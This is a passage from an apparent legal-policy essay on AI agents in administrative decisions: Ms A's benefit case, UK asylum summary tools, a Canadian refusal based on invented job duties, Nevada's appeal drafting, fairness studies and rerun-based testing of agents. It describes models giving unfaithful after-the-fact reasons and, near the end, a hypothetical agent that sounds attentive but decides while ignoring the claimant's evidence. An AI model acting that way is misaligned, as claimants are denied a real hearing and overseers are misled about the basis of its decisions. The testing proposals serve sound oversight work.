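An official with a file and a legal test has more to reason from than a shopper choosing stockings. But in the war crimes experiment that Posner and Saran repeated on models, a general's manner after the war affected the decisions of trained judges who had a full set of briefs, and a judge would be unlikely to cite that influence in an opinion.

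So officials' stated reasons are not a reliable standard for judging an agent's. This doesn't dispose of the objection to models, though, because a model's unfaithfulness repeats across every case it handles, as its biases do. In the agent's favour, unfaithful reasons should be easier to prove against it than against an official, provided that the agency has kept the same model, instructions and file. Researchers could show that sympathy moved the judges as a group, but not that it moved any particular judge, because nobody can wipe a judge's memory and have them decide the same appeal again. But an agency can rerun its agent on Ms A's file with one fact changed as many times as it likes.

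### Reasons supplied late

To guard against reasons made up afterwards, courts restrict the use of reasons given after a decision. Under the English rule, for which Sales cites the Court of Appeal's decision in Bancoult (2007), a decision-maker who had to give reasons at the time of the decision can't ordinarily amplify or change them later, particularly without a record from the time that supports the new version. But courts have considered explanations in later letters where the public body gave no reasons at first, and have sometimes refused to annul a decision when adequate reasons arrived before the hearing, since ordering new reasons would serve no purpose. American law has a similar rule under SEC v. Chenery (1943), which allows a court to uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency relied on at the time.

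The rule helps less with a model than with a human official. If Ms A complains and an official asks the agent to explain its decision, the model has no memory of deciding beyond the text it receives. It writes a new explanation from the file and the letter, and this may be as plausible as the original explanation without being any more accurate.

Writing the reasons first doesn't guarantee that they are true either. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps a reader predict its answers to altered questions, using other models as the readers. Explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than reasoning written before it, with average gains of 0.315 and 0.302 for the weaker reader. The order in which a model gives its reasons and its answer is therefore poor evidence of whether the reasons are real.

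The rule would still be worth applying to agents, because it stops an agency from searching for better reasons after the fact. After receiving a claim, an agency could have its agent generate fifty explanations, more than a human official would have the patience to write, and send the court the best one. Sales thinks judges should examine late explanations with particular care if the official responsible for a system can't explain its decision. That should cover an officer who merely pastes in a second explanation from the agent.

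### Does the law ask for true reasons?

Most courts would never ask whether adequate, timely reasons were also the real ones. In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel consider American agencies that use AI to write general rules. They accept that an agency may be unable to confirm that a model's justification reflects how it reached its result. But they expect courts to check whether the published reasons are coherent and address the evidence and the main objections, and to examine how the agency used AI only if something else arouses suspicion. The Canadian rulings on visa software take much the same approach to individual decisions.

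Pesch also argues that reasons written by a model can satisfy the duty in some circumstances if officials can effectively oversee the system. Pasquale objects that only a human can give reasons at all, and that objection would still apply even if a model scored perfectly on every test of faithfulness.

The law sometimes requires an authority to give its actual reasons, not just adequate ones. Section 39 of the German Act refers to the grounds that led the authority to its decision, and the EU's Court of Justice requires an explanation of the principles actually applied. The U.S. Supreme Court came close to requiring the same in Department of Commerce v. New York (2019). The Secretary of Commerce had said that adding a citizenship question to the census would help to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal records showed that he had settled on the question first, and that his staff had then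 looked for another department to request it. The Court concluded that the explanation seemed contrived and sent the decision back, but it also held that courts may not reject an agency's stated reasons merely because the agency might also have had unstated ones.

This is a fairly workable test for agents. An American court would probably uphold an agent's decision that depended on the address records and very slightly on something else. An agent that would have stopped Ms A's benefit whatever the records showed, and then cited the records, seems much more like the Secretary in the census case. That case depended on internal documents that agencies seldom have to hand over, and a claimant would similarly need the agency to disclose reruns of her case or let her expert run them.

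Her options depend on the results. If the decision changes when someone corrects her spelling, the agent relied on something irrelevant, and a court could quash the decision without examining the stated reasons. If it changes when someone removes the record of an earlier missed appointment that the letter never mentioned, the agent may have been entitled to consider the appointment, but she could complain that the agency gave incomplete reasons and never let her respond on that point. If the decision stays the same when someone removes the address records, the agency has to explain what the decision was based on, and its only evidence is the agent's own account.

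## What systems already in use show

The best-documented systems public bodies use today do less than the agent imagined for Ms A. They summarise interviews, look up policy or draft rulings, and an official then decides or signs. Their use provides evidence about assisting and drafting, the two arrangements that depend on how much work the official actually does.

### Asylum interviews in Britain

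Britain's Home Office decides asylum claims largely based on an interview, whose transcript can run to 50 pages or more. Since 27 April 2026, a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation has given caseworkers a short summary of the transcript. Another tool, Asylum Policy Search, in general use since July 2025, is a chat window that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in the applicant's country. Open Rights Group, a campaign group that investigated both tools for six months, reports that they run on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Both tools assist caseworkers with their work on a claim. The summaries affect the duty to hear, because they come between the official and the applicant's own words, and the policy search affects the duty to investigate.

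The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots that ran between May and December 2024. In the first round of the summary pilot, 60 caseworkers had the tool and 15 did not, while in the search pilot 50 had it and 30 did not. Caseworkers in both pilots logged their own cases. Those with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less on each transcript. Those with the search tool saved 37 minutes per case, 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. A check of a sample of decisions found that those made with and without the tools were about equally sound.

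The finding about quality is weaker than it looks because specialists read all the summaries before any caseworker saw them and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore compared officials who had vetted summaries with officials who had none, but in ordinary use nobody vets the summaries first. All the caseworkers the department interviewed said the summaries had not influenced their decisions. They may be right, but people are bad at identifying what influenced them, as the shoppers choosing stockings were. In a survey that only 26 users answered, 23% (about six people) were not fully confident in the summaries.

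Home Office specialists have checked some summaries since the rollout. The table shows their results alongside those of the department's checks on its officials' own work. The first set comes from the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, and the second from *An inspection of asylum casework* by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration.

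| Work checked | Number checked | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| AI summaries before the pilot, 2024 | All | 9% |
| AI summaries in live use, first review, April to July 2026 | 203 | 22% |
| The same summaries, counting only those that also failed a second review | 203 | 15% |
| Officials' interviews, year to October 2025 | 2,566 | 36% |
| Officials' decisions, year to October 2025 | 3,040 | 46% |

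The rows use different marking schemes, so they don't show that the tool is better than the officials or that it got worse after the pilot. The checkers thought the outcome was still correct in most of the failed decisions, and they judged 6% of all decisions to be both unsatisfactory and wrong. Open Rights Group estimates that the department processed about 70,000 cases in those months, so the specialists looked at summaries from only roughly three in every thousand.

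*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), which draws on the department's replies to freedom of information requests, reports that a summary fails the department's marking scheme if it is useless for getting to know the case or scores badly on factual consistency. Reviewers also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score on this cannot fail it. This is a serious gap, because Rickman's study of care notes found that Gemma treated women worse mainly through omissions, and the scheme would let such summaries pass.

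Ministers answer that a flawed summary does little harm because the official reads everything anyway. Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, says in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes saved had been spent reviewing the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces that review.

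At least part of the saving may have an innocent explanation. In the inspector's 2025 survey, 73% of caseworkers said they always or often used a model in which the official who interviews the applicant also decides the claim. An official who sat through the interview may only need a reminder, and pilot users did call the summary a refresher. Illingworth's objection is much stronger when the official deciding the claim never met the applicant. The evaluation doesn't record how many caseworkers opened the full transcript, which would have done much to settle the matter. According to Open Rights Group's briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions*, the department does not require caseworkers to check the tools' output against the source. The pilot summaries didn't show where in the transcript a statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple.

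Decisions haven't sped up overall as promised, either. Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of first decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than a year earlier, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. The tools may have had nothing to do with this, since the inspector found that 42% of caseworkers had left within a year, which would slow any department.

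### What asylum applicants may know

Applicants can correct the record of their interview but never see the summary made from it. The department does not tell them that a tool summarised their case. In another written answer, Norris said that the department releases no details of its processes or tools to claimants, and that adding AI had not changed this.

Three barristers argued in March 2026 that the Home Office's use of AI in asylum decisions is probably unlawful. Open Rights Group commissioned their opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026). According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, they think fairness entitles applicants to know that the department is using AI and to receive the AI summary, because the applicant is the person best placed to correct it. They also argue that the Tameside duty may require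 the department to investigate the tools' accuracy, their potential for bias, and whether it could save the same time without AI. An official who relies on a summary may also overlook evidence that the law requires them to consider, or base a decision on a factual mistake.

Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays the Home Office's public reply that trained caseworkers make the decisions and AI only helps them find their way around interview records and policy. If that is accurate, the AI summary resembles a colleague's private note, and English courts since *Arlidge* have not generally required departments to show people their internal papers. But if officials decide the claim from the summary instead of the applicant's own account, withholding it is hard to reconcile with the duty to hear the applicant. The barristers'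 case on disclosure therefore largely depends on how officials read the file, which only the Home Office can measure.

The policy search raises fewer questions about disclosure, because most of the country notes are public, but it raises more about accuracy. Pilot users reported that they got sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries. EIN reports that the department had stopped testing the tool by August 2026, although ministers had pointed to continued testing in April. Testing seems a strange thing to cut after the Moroccan asylum appeal, in which the Home Office cited a country note that nobody could find.

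Officials may use AI tools in their work even when their department does not permit it. The inspector found that officials had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews, although the department did not permit Copilot for either. In the inspector's survey, 38 of 252 caseworkers said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones, though some of that use may have been harmless. The inspector is considering whether to examine the official tools next year.

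### A job description that an officer had verified

In March 2026 the Toronto Star reported that Canada's immigration department had refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. According to Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, the refusal described her work as wiring control circuits, building robot panels, programming and troubleshooting. She had never done any of this or mentioned it in her application. The letter disclosed that generative AI had supported the processing, apparently for the first time in a Canadian immigration refusal. It added that an officer had verified all the generated content and that AI had not made or recommended the decision.

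The department refused the application on the ground that the applicant's duties did not match the work experience she claimed (Peoples Gazette, 2026). Her lawyer asked how any human being could have read the generated description and believed it matched his client (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). Perhaps the officer never compared the description with her application, or compared it with someone else's. The department describes the tool as an assistant, but the text it generated supplied the ground for refusal. When a whole case depends on one fact, as this one did, preparing the material comes close to making the decision.

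The letter failed three duties. The officer did not check a fact that was easy to confirm in the application, the reasons described someone else's job, and the applicant's account of her work had no effect on the result. A Canadian court could set the decision aside without considering AI, because the reasons do not address the evidence, and that was enough in the disputes over the Chinook spreadsheet tool.

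This is one refusal out of a very large number, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. It came to light because the mistake was absurd. If the letter had described Adé as a laboratory technician, the officer would have been less likely to notice the mistake, and Adé would have found it harder to prove. The disclosure helped her because her lawyer knew at once where to look, whereas an asylum applicant in Britain with a bad summary would have no such clue.

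### Unemployment appeals in Nevada

Nevada's employment department uses a tool built by Google to draft referees' rulings. After the referee holds a hearing, at which both sides give evidence, the tool reviews the transcript and documents, checks Nevada law and writes a ruling for the referee to sign. The tool mainly affects the duty to give reasons, but it also affects the duty to investigate, because it selects the evidence that the ruling discusses.

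Nevada's plan to use AI in unemployment appeals took much longer than its promoters expected. In June 2025, CDO Magazine's *Nevada Uses AI to Slash Unemployment Claims Backlog* (2025) reported that the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) was reviewing claims with an AI tool that was 99.99% accurate and, according to the state's chief information officer, made reviews 30 times faster. That September, DETR described its appeals project in an award submission, *Transforming Public Service* (2025). In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the appeals tool was still some weeks from launch because its accuracy had disappointed the agency. In tests on old appeals, it had sometimes cited the wrong law and missed documents. The director said the agency had fixed both faults. *Wrong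 answers, faster*, a later opinion column in The Nevada Independent by the consultant Bryan Driscoll, says the department has now rolled the tool out.

The 99.99% figure may be for a simpler task than writing a ruling, such as copying details from a form. For appeals, the contract with Google requires that state workers find the tool's decisions correct nine times out of ten, and the state hopes for somewhat better. Suppose the tool drafts 1,000 rulings and gets 100 wrong. Referees who catch 80 of the errors would let 20 wrong rulings through, while referees who catch only 20 would let 80 through. At this level of accuracy, the number of wrong rulings issued depends heavily on how many errors the referees catch. Neither the newspaper's report nor Driscoll's column gives the number of drafts that referees have changed.

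The agency's figure of five minutes per ruling, which Pasquale criticised, covers only the tool's work. The referee's review adds 10 to 30 minutes, while an unaided ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours. Simple appeals may therefore take longer with the tool than without it. The time saved comes from complicated appeals, where a half-hour review is also least likely to find a missing document.

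An important strength of Nevada's arrangement is that the referee who signs has heard the parties, which meets the rule from Morgan that the one who decides must hear. A referee who leaves the hearing with a view of who was telling the truth can test the draft against it. That advantage would mostly disappear if referees habitually waited for the draft before making up their minds. Driscoll thinks the workplace pushes them to do this, since a referee who keeps rejecting drafts holds up a process that management built for speed. He offers no evidence from Nevada, but his account of the incentives is believable.

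### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits

Two older scandals involved no language models. Under the Australian scheme known as Robodebt, the welfare agency compared the income that people had reported each fortnight with annual totals from the tax office. Software spread the annual total evenly across the year and treated any difference as a sign of overpayment. Someone who worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six therefore appeared to have hidden income while on benefits. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and later refunded or cancelled well over A$1 billion. The software often decided cases without an official looking at them. The agency had a duty to investigate, but instead it required people to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes by finding payslips several years old.

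The Dutch tax authority used a risk score to select childcare benefit claims for inspection, and not having Dutch nationality raised the score. Officials reviewed the selected claims by hand but, according to Amnesty International's 2021 report, received no information about why the system had selected them. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often demanding that they repay years of benefits, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Human review did not protect the families, and an official who sees a high score without the reason for it has little basis for deciding that the score is wrong.

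A language model would avoid the particular mistake in Robodebt if it read the payslips and noticed that the work had stopped in December. It would also give the Dutch official a reason, but a fluent reason could be more persuasive than a bare score, whether or not it is right.

### Whether an official's check catches the errors

All these arrangements rely on officials to notice when the machine is wrong. Automation bias would undermine the arrangements, and the evidence on how strongly it affects officials is mixed.

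Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, to test whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. Participants received advice on a personnel decision from one or the other. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm, and the result held for the 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment. This counts against the idea that officials are especially deferential to computers. It does not show that they check an algorithm's advice properly, since they may also defer too much to human experts. The third experiment also took place soon after the childcare scandal, when Dutch officials had good reason to be wary of algorithms.

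In a more recent experiment, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not remove the discrimination. Because they saw one applicant at a time, they could hardly have noticed the pattern of discrimination. The participants were personnel and banking staff rather than public officials, but their task was quite similar to a caseworker's.

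Wrong advice from an AI can mislead people even when they have the facts in front of them and are free to reject it. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. All of them had completed a training course in using AI. One group received only correct advice and scored about 85%. The other received advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases and scored about 73%.

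The drop was only about 12 points, so the doctors must have rejected or corrected much of the bad advice rather than rubber-stamping it. A benefits officer might do better than the doctors, because checking an address is easier than diagnosing a disease, or worse, because the officer has more files to review and less professional standing. Studies of caseworkers reviewing letters written by a current model would be more direct evidence than studies of doctors or recruiters.

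Rare errors are probably harder to catch than the frequent ones in the doctors' trial. Officials have good reason to keep looking when they find a mistake in every tenth draft, but they will eventually stop if they find one in every five hundred. A model that makes fewer mistakes could therefore leave its reviewers less likely to catch each one. Fewer mistakes may still get through overall, which is good for most claimants, but the agency could not claim that review protects Ms A if her case is the rare one with a mistake.

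The evidence supports giving these reviews less weight than the law does. Review by an official catches some errors, especially if the official knows the case independently, as the Nevada referee does. It is poor at catching omissions and patterns across many cases, and a statement that it took place proves very little.

### How well human-run agencies hear people

It is fairer to compare these systems with real officials than with ideal ones. The inspector's report on British asylum casework describes interviews that the department expected to last two hours, though more than 80% of the caseworkers surveyed thought this too short. Case files showed officials asking applicants to limit their answers and failing to explore important facts. Staff liked semi-scripted interview guides because their training had left gaps, but inspectors found that the guides meant some applicants weren't listened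 to.

Officials could spend the time AI saves on longer interviews, but the department did not seem to be moving toward this. It raised caseworkers' productivity targets in July 2025, when none of its main units was meeting the quality target. If officials only use the saved time to decide more claims, applicants will get a quicker answer, which matters to people who wait for months, but they won't get a better hearing.

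Some agencies fail to hear people at all. Missouri requires applicants for food benefits to complete an interview, and many had to do so through a state call centre that could not handle the number of calls. People waited on hold for hours or got cut off, and the state then refused their applications because they had not done the interview. At one point, missed interviews accounted for about half of all refusals. In Holmes v. Knodell (2024), a federal judge ruled that the state was violating federal food-benefit and disability law. The lead plaintiff, Mary Holmes, was seriously ill and had repeatedly failed to get through.

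An AI agent that answered the phone at once, asked the interview questions and passed a recording to an official would have served her better. The agent would only be assisting the official, so most objections to letting a machine decide would not apply. Even if the official read only a summary of the call, that would be better than refusing her for missing an interview that the state had made almost impossible to attend.

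Claimants' use of AI is also adding to the pressure on agencies. Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles unfair dismissal claims, has attributed part of a steep rise in its caseload to AI tools that make applications easy to write. These tools must help some people with good claims who would once have given up at the form. Other applicants will submit long, polished applications that obscure the one relevant fact or cite cases that do not exist.

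An agency with the same number of officials then has less time for each person and more reason to have a model read the submissions. Ms A might ask a chatbot to write her letter about the old address, and the agency's agent might reduce that letter to two lines for an official. If the chatbot misstated the date of her move, the official would be checking a summary that repeated the error, and the quickest way to discover it would be to phone her.

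## Whether people feel fairly treated by an AI decision-maker

If the agency's agent phoned Ms A, she would learn that a machine was handling her case, and she might feel that nobody had heard her, however well it followed up her answers. That feeling would be evidence about whether the agency had met its duty to hear her, because the UK Supreme Court said in Osborn that one purpose of a hearing is to spare people a sense of injustice. It could also affect how she responds to the decision, since research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler has found that people who believe a procedure is fair are more likely to obey the law and accept decisions. But it would not settle whether the agency had done its duty, and a court would not annul a lawful decision because the claimant resented it.

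### Judges, algorithms and a smudged camera

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) had Americans read about a man who, depending on the version, was refused a refund for a smudged $2,500 camera, was denied bail, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. The man either had a hearing or did not, and an outsider either could or could not work out how much each factor had counted. At a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. A second, larger experiment used only the bail case. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

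| What changed | Effect on rating, 2020 (1,710 people, three cases) | Effect on rating, 2021 (5,086 people, bail only) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decided instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John had a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| People could work out how the decision came about | +0.31 | +0.30 |

People rated human decision-makers as somewhat fairer than algorithms, by roughly a third of a standard deviation in the larger experiment. The gap was about as wide for the camera as for the prison sentence, although one might expect people to insist on a human when a decision involves blame. A hearing raised the ratings of human and machine judges by about the same amount, so participants saw some value in a hearing before a machine too.

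The researchers also estimated which beliefs accounted for the gap. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy explained 29% of it, doubts about its thoroughness 27%, and the belief that it did not understand John's perspective 12%. Beliefs about whether John had a chance to voice his arguments explained only 2%. These estimates depend on strong, untestable assumptions. If they are roughly right, much of the objection is that the algorithm may make mistakes, and better evidence of its accuracy could answer that. That would only partly support Sales's argument that people want a fellow human to listen to them.

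Chen and colleagues suggest that agencies could close the gap in perceived fairness with better procedure. In the bail experiment, participants rated an algorithm that held a hearing and made an understandable decision about as fair as a human who did neither. This helps with decisions that officials now make on paper, without hearing anyone. It doesn't help much in Ms A's case, because the law already requires the official to consider her answer and give reasons, and participants still rated the human as fairer when both deciders did the same things.

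### What reasons add

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested the duty to give reasons on 4,250 people in Germany. Each participant read about a mother applying for a bilingual daycare place, a student applying for a master's programme, and an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister. Human decisions came in a letter with an official's signature, and automated ones in a letter with a sentence at the top saying they were automated.

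The letters came in five versions. One gave only the result, one said that the authority had followed "the applicable regulations", and one added the general criteria. The other two applied the criteria to the person. The mother learned either that her chosen daycare centres were full, or that she could have got a place if she had considered centres further away.

Without reasons, people rated the automated decision about 0.58 points lower on a seven-point scale than the one signed by a human. With reasons about the individual case, the difference shrank to about 0.2. These reasons raised ratings of automated decisions by more than a point and ratings of human decisions by about 0.8. This is probably the most encouraging result for the use of AI agents, which can write such reasons easily.

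But the participants could not tell whether the reasons were true, and they also gave credit for empty ones. The reference to "the applicable regulations" raised ratings by about 0.3 points for automated decisions and 0.4 for human ones. In the university case, a signed letter with this formula was rated as highly as one with individual reasons. A German authority that sent the formula letter would very likely breach section 39 of the Administrative Procedure Act.

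### People who depend on benefits

Participants in both studies came from the general public, and most of them will never face the decision they rated. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compared people who claim welfare benefits with people who do not, in three experiments with 3,249 participants in the United States and Britain. In the first two experiments, participants used a scale from 0 to 100 to show whether they preferred a public servant or an AI program that was faster but wrongly refused more people.

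Americans would accept about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals for each week saved, and the British about 5 points. In both countries, claimants were less willing than other people to let the AI decide, by nearly 6 points on the scale. In the third experiment, where people chose between two AI programs, claimants gave speed only about half the weight that other people did, although speed is the main benefit that governments advertise.

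People who did not claim benefits also overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Those who had claimed other benefits in the past or knew a current claimant were not detectably more accurate. Officials who choose an agent for a benefits agency are mostly not claimants, so they would be unwise to rely on their own sense of what Ms A would accept, or on a poll of the whole population.

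One British group also read that anyone who felt wrongly refused could appeal. The participants believed this, but it made no significant difference to their preferences. A right to human review may therefore do little to reassure claimants beforehand, though it may still correct mistakes. Even when the AI and the public servant were equally fast and accurate, British participants slightly preferred the public servant (45 on the scale). No option included an AI that made fewer mistakes than officials, so the study can't show whether greater accuracy would lead claimants to prefer the AI.

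Earlier work on tax audits had similarly mixed results. Ingrams, Kaufmann and Jacobs (2021), in *In AI we trust?*, reported that people thought an AI-led decision involved less red tape than a human one but was less trustworthy.

### What an official's name adds

Most agencies now require an official to sign decisions, so it is more practical to ask how people react when a human and a machine share the work. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decider was a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision. Adding the human eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic deciders, even when the human barely looked at the recommendation.

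*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 264 people were told different things about who had made a legal decision. They rated the decision less fair when they believed an AI judge had made it, and about as fair as a human decision when they believed a human and an AI had made it together.

The 2026 court study warns of "human-washing", in which token supervision makes a bad system look legitimate. The danger is greatest when an agent drafts a letter and an official signs it. Experiments on oversight suggest that a quick review misses many errors, but the review's speed seems not to affect how fair people think the process is. An agency that tracked only satisfaction scores would therefore have no reason to give officials more than a minute to review each letter.

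The reassurance was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. It may not carry over to every field either. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labelled as joint human and AI work no more empathetic or reliable than advice labelled as AI alone, and less so than advice labelled as a human's. Perhaps a judge with the final say reassures people more than a doctor who seems to have had help with the writing, but nobody appears to have tested this on benefits letters.

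### Feeling heard, until the label appears

These studies measure reactions to a description of a hearing. Other studies give people replies from a person or a model and ask whether they felt heard. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separately varied who wrote a reply and who the recipient thought had written it. AI replies made people feel more heard than human ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects roughly cancelled out when both kinds of reply were accurately labelled, and people felt equally heard by either.

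*Empathy on Demand* (2026) studied support for people facing verbal harassment. Participants' average score for feeling heard was 5.43 after a model's reply, 4.15 after an expert's and 4.39 after a non-expert's. Labels had a smaller effect in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), where 500 people rated advice 3.08 for emotional empathy when it was labelled as coming from an AI and 3.41 when it was labelled as coming from a human.

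These findings give agencies an incentive not to tell claimants that an AI agent is involved, since that would be the simplest way to make them feel heard. Asylum applicants in Britain are already not told when a tool has summarised their interview. Withholding this information would improve an agency's ratings but make it harder for people to spot and challenge a machine's mistakes.

Whether people can choose an AI also matters. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) report that people choose to receive human empathy even though they rate AI empathy higher. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) suggests that the advantage of AI support depends on people having chosen it. Benefits claimants normally have no choice about who handles their claim. An agency could let them choose between a human and an AI interviewer at little cost, provided that it employed enough officials to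 prevent long waits for a human.

The replies in these studies offered comfort, which is only part of what a claimant needs. In their follow-up, Yin and colleagues found that the AI was better than people at giving emotional support without adding many practical suggestions. For Ms A, a practical suggestion such as "send us your tenancy agreement" could be more useful than sympathy.

### People with real disputes

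Evidence from people with something at stake is scarce. *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (Park, 2025) reports the nearest experiment, in which 1,000 people took part online in a simulated court mediation, where a mediator helps the parties to agree. Some dealt with a chatbot mediator, and some received a settlement plan written by an AI. They were sceptical at first, but much less so after going through the process and reading the plan, and they often judged the AI's plans fairer and more accurate than human ones. Neither use of AI significantly changed their willingness to accept the plan. However, Ms A cannot refuse a decision in the way that parties to a mediation can refuse a plan.

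The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator handles construction disputes between real parties on documents alone. The AI summarises each side's case, and the parties check the summary before the analysis goes further. The association explains that parties often feel a judge or arbitrator has not properly understood them (Mayer Brown, 2025). A human arbitrator then evaluates the case and issues the award (American Arbitration Association, *AI Arbitrator*). The association does not seem to have published how the losing parties felt. The design is still worth copying, because a party who can correct the summary influences what the decider reads. Ms A could do the same with two lines about her address.

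There is little data yet from real cases handled by AI mediators. Dyspute.ai, which sells one, was just starting to collect some in 2026, according to Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion*. Most of the evidence for now comes from surveys of potential clients. Choi interviewed 12 and surveyed 152 for *Using AI in My Disputes?*, and found them more willing to accept AI in a mediator's preparation than during the session itself. That would favour letting an agent assist with a hearing over letting it conduct one.

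### Imagined cases and changing attitudes

Someone who only reads that John Smith had a hearing cannot tell whether the algorithm ignored what he said. Ms A would notice if her letter gave the wrong month for her move, and she would care far more about the outcome than a reader of John's case would. *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* (Neuroscience News) describes an online experiment on redistributing money in which over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm as the decider but rated human decisions more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and ideas of fairness, so an agency could probably raise its survey scores more by approving more claims than by improving its hearings. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia avoided this problem by making John lose every time. An agency that surveys claimants should likewise compare refused claimants with other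 refused claimants.

Attitudes may also have changed. Their two experiments took place in 2020 and 2021, before most people had talked to a chatbot, and described a statistical program rather than an agent that could ask John a question. More than a billion people now use AI. Labroots (2024) reports that Wakslak said the effects she and her colleagues found may change, and Park's participants came to view the AI more favorably within a single session. But familiarity could worsen attitudes among claimants who have received a letter describing somebody else's job. Dong and colleagues' results from 2025 suggest that some resistance remained, at least among benefit claimants.

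### A pleasant agent that ignores the answer

Suppose the agent thanks Ms A for explaining, restates her account and says that moving house while ill must have been exhausting. It then decides from the attendance record alone, without opening the address history. She might well give the call the top rating, but the agency would still have breached the duty to hear, because nothing she said could have affected the result. Another agent might send her one curt message asking when she moved and whom she told, check her reply against the records and restore the payment. This agent would have fulfilled the duty, though she might rate it lower.

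The risk is greater with language models because they are good at sounding attentive. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) describes the popular replies as following a template, and such replies need not depend on much of what the person said. An official who isn't listening often shows it by looking at the clock or asking the same question twice, so the claimant at least knows to complain.

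Low scores are more informative than high ones because claimants who say that nobody answered their point may be right, and the agency can check their files. The legal test of appearances is also stricter than a satisfaction survey, because the observer in Porter v Magill knows how the process worked. Ms A would probably change her opinion of the pleasant call if she learned that the agent had never opened her address history.

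## How an agency could test an agent before and during use

An agency can run Ms A's file twice, changing one fact the second time, to tell the pleasant agent that ignores her from the curt one that checks her story. Satisfaction scores would not distinguish them, and neither would a few sample letters, since both agents write well. The method works for all four duties, but each needs a different change to the file.

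Before an agency tests an agent on a file, somebody has to write down what a lawful response would be. A few experienced officials and a lawyer could do this separately and then compare answers. If they disagree about the outcome, the agency should not mark the agent right or wrong on that file. It can still use the file to test for unequal treatment, because that test only checks whether the agent gives the same answer twice.

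### Four tests on Ms A's file

In this version of her case, the agency posted the appointment letter on 12 May.

To test the duty to hear, the tester writes two replies from Ms A. In the first, she says only that she never saw the letter. In the second, she adds that she phoned the agency on 4 May to report her move, and attaches the text message it sent to confirm the call. If the panel considers this evidence decisive, the agent should continue the payments and mention the text message in its letter. An agent that thanks her for the message but stops the benefit fails the test. An agent that continues the payments in both versions has probably not taken account of her evidence either. The tester also needs a control version with an addition that should change nothing, such as a threat to complain, because some models change their decision when a person simply insists.

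The hearing test also exposes an agent whose instructions fix the result in advance. Such an agent would stop the benefit whatever Ms A attached. Ascher and Lewis warn in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that a model may be unable to question the premises of its prompt, so that its "mind" can close "at the push of a button". Their warning is about agencies that use AI to make general rules, but it applies equally to individual cases.

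To test impartiality, the tester changes a detail in the file that should not affect the result, such as Ms A's gender, the ethnic origin her name suggests, or her spelling mistakes. The tester also runs some files twice without changes to see how much the agent's answers vary on identical input.

The test of reasons starts from the agent's letter. If the letter cites records that show no change of address before 12 May, the tester edits the records to show a change on 5 May and runs the file 20 more times. If the agent still stops the benefit in 18 of those runs, the missing record was not the real reason, or not the only one. The tester then alters other facts, alone and together, to find out which ones affect the decision. As a control, the tester also alters facts that the letter does not rely on, which should not change the result.

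To test the duty to investigate, the tester plants a contradiction in the file. The address field shows the old flat, but a scanned housing form elsewhere in the file, dated 6 May, gives the new one. The agent should find the form, ask Ms A or the housing office about it, and wait for an answer before deciding. In another version, the log of returned mail does not open, and the agent has to mention this in its report. Some files must be complete, because otherwise an agent that always asked another question would get full marks.

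### What a clean result leaves open

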